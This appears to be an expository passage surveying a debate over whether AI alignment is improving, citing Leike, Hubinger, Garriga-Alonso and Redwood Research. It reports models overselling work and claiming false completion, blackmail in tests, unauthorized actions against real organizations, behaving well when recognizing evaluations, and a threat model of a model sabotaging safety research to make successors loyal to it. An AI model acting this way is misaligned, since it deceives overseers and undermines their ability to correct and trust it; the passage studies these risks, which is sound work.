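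Leike attributes much of this to simple measures. Anthropic added some training data aimed at harmful actions by agents, and the rate of such actions in its tests fell to essentially zero. He also argues that developers only need a system that is about as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do the rest of the work of aligning a superintelligence. People could still read and understand such a system's work. He concludes that alignment increasingly looks solvable, but acknowledges that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because current models are not really superhuman.

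However, Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate poorly predicted its behavior in situations unlike its training. Later in 2026, models from both Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorized action against real people or organizations in AISI's cybersecurity challenge.

Leike addresses the possibility that models behaved well only because they recognized the tests. Anthropic found and removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 more aware of being evaluated, and the resulting model was less aware and better behaved. He concludes that recognition has some effect but explains little of the progress. His evidence predates the much higher rates of recognition found in some later models.

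Others doubt that current models are well aligned. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that models oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they haven't. This happens mostly on large or difficult tasks and on work that a program can't easily check. The documented successes provide the least evidence about these kinds of work, because researchers have measured most of them on short tasks with clear scoring.

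Better conduct may also not be enough if failures do more harm. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) accepts that more capable models have also been better aligned, but judges that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes. For example, if the rate of serious failures halves while the average harm per failure quadruples, the expected harm doubles.

### The difficulties still ahead

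*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) starts from an assessment close to the optimists'. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned". People can still read what these models do and correct any problem they find, but he remains very worried because that will stop working when the models' actions are too complex for people to understand.

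In early 2024, he had listed three ways in which a model might become misaligned and estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic.

| Source of misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 | Hubinger's view in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone | 5–10% | Down to 1–5%, because pretrained models have remained predictors |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Has happened, but only with characters that are easy to detect |
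| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and barely encountered so far |

The misaligned characters seen so far have been easy to detect because they write out their plans or do something as blatant as blackmail. Hubinger thinks they resemble AI systems from fiction. As models become more capable, he expects training to favor characters based on the model's own prediction of how a real superintelligence would behave, and these could hide their intentions much better.

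Long tasks worry him more because they can reward power-seeking directly. An AI system that runs a business for years will earn more if it gathers resources, gains influence and avoids being shut down. He expects enough training of this kind to produce an agent with consistent long-term goals, and most such agents would have a reason to pretend to be aligned. The correct cases provide little evidence about this, because XLand episodes lasted two minutes and the instruction-following tests mostly involved single replies.

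In the discussion under *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Garriga-Alonso replies that training starts from a model of human text with a large, well-defined concept of goodness, rather than picking agents at random from all that are mathematically possible. He doubts that reinforcement learning will push hard enough to move the model away from that concept. (The reply is unsigned in some copies, but Transformer quotes it as his.) He also thinks developers can recover from many failures, because no single new model will be able to take over the world, and that each aligned model can then help align a slightly more capable successor.

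Burns and colleagues' chess experiments give this plan some support, since a chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one, worked better for the largest students than direct supervision by the smallest model. The plan depends on the steps staying small. Hubinger expects them to grow, because he sees progress in capabilities as exponential. Another commenter questions whether that means anything without a unit of measurement. Suppose the length of task that a model completes half the time doubles with each generation, from one hour to two, then four, then eight. The steps grow from one hour to four if measured by difference, but stay the same size if measured by ratio.

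The commenter also compares the models' success rates on a two-hour task. If the task splits into two independent one-hour parts, the older model completes both with probability $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, while its successor completes the task with probability 0.5. The same comparison holds at every later doubling, which suggests a constant gap. Hubinger answers that some tasks can't be divided this way, and that overseeing a smarter system may be one of them.

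Hubinger agrees that a single new model probably couldn't seize control. His main fear is that a misaligned model doing safety research could quietly sabotage the research and make the next model loyal to it instead of to people. Garriga-Alonso expects earlier models to have plenty of time to examine such a model, and expects the sabotage to show up in its written reasoning or internal activity. Hubinger replies that sabotage can be as simple as reversing the sign of a result, which takes very little reasoning.

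Apollo Research's test of falsified data labels comes closest to this situation. GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in that test, and Garriga-Alonso's plan requires that kind of improvement. But Astra often wrote that it was being evaluated, and a model inclined to sabotage research would have a strong incentive to behave well in a test it recognized.
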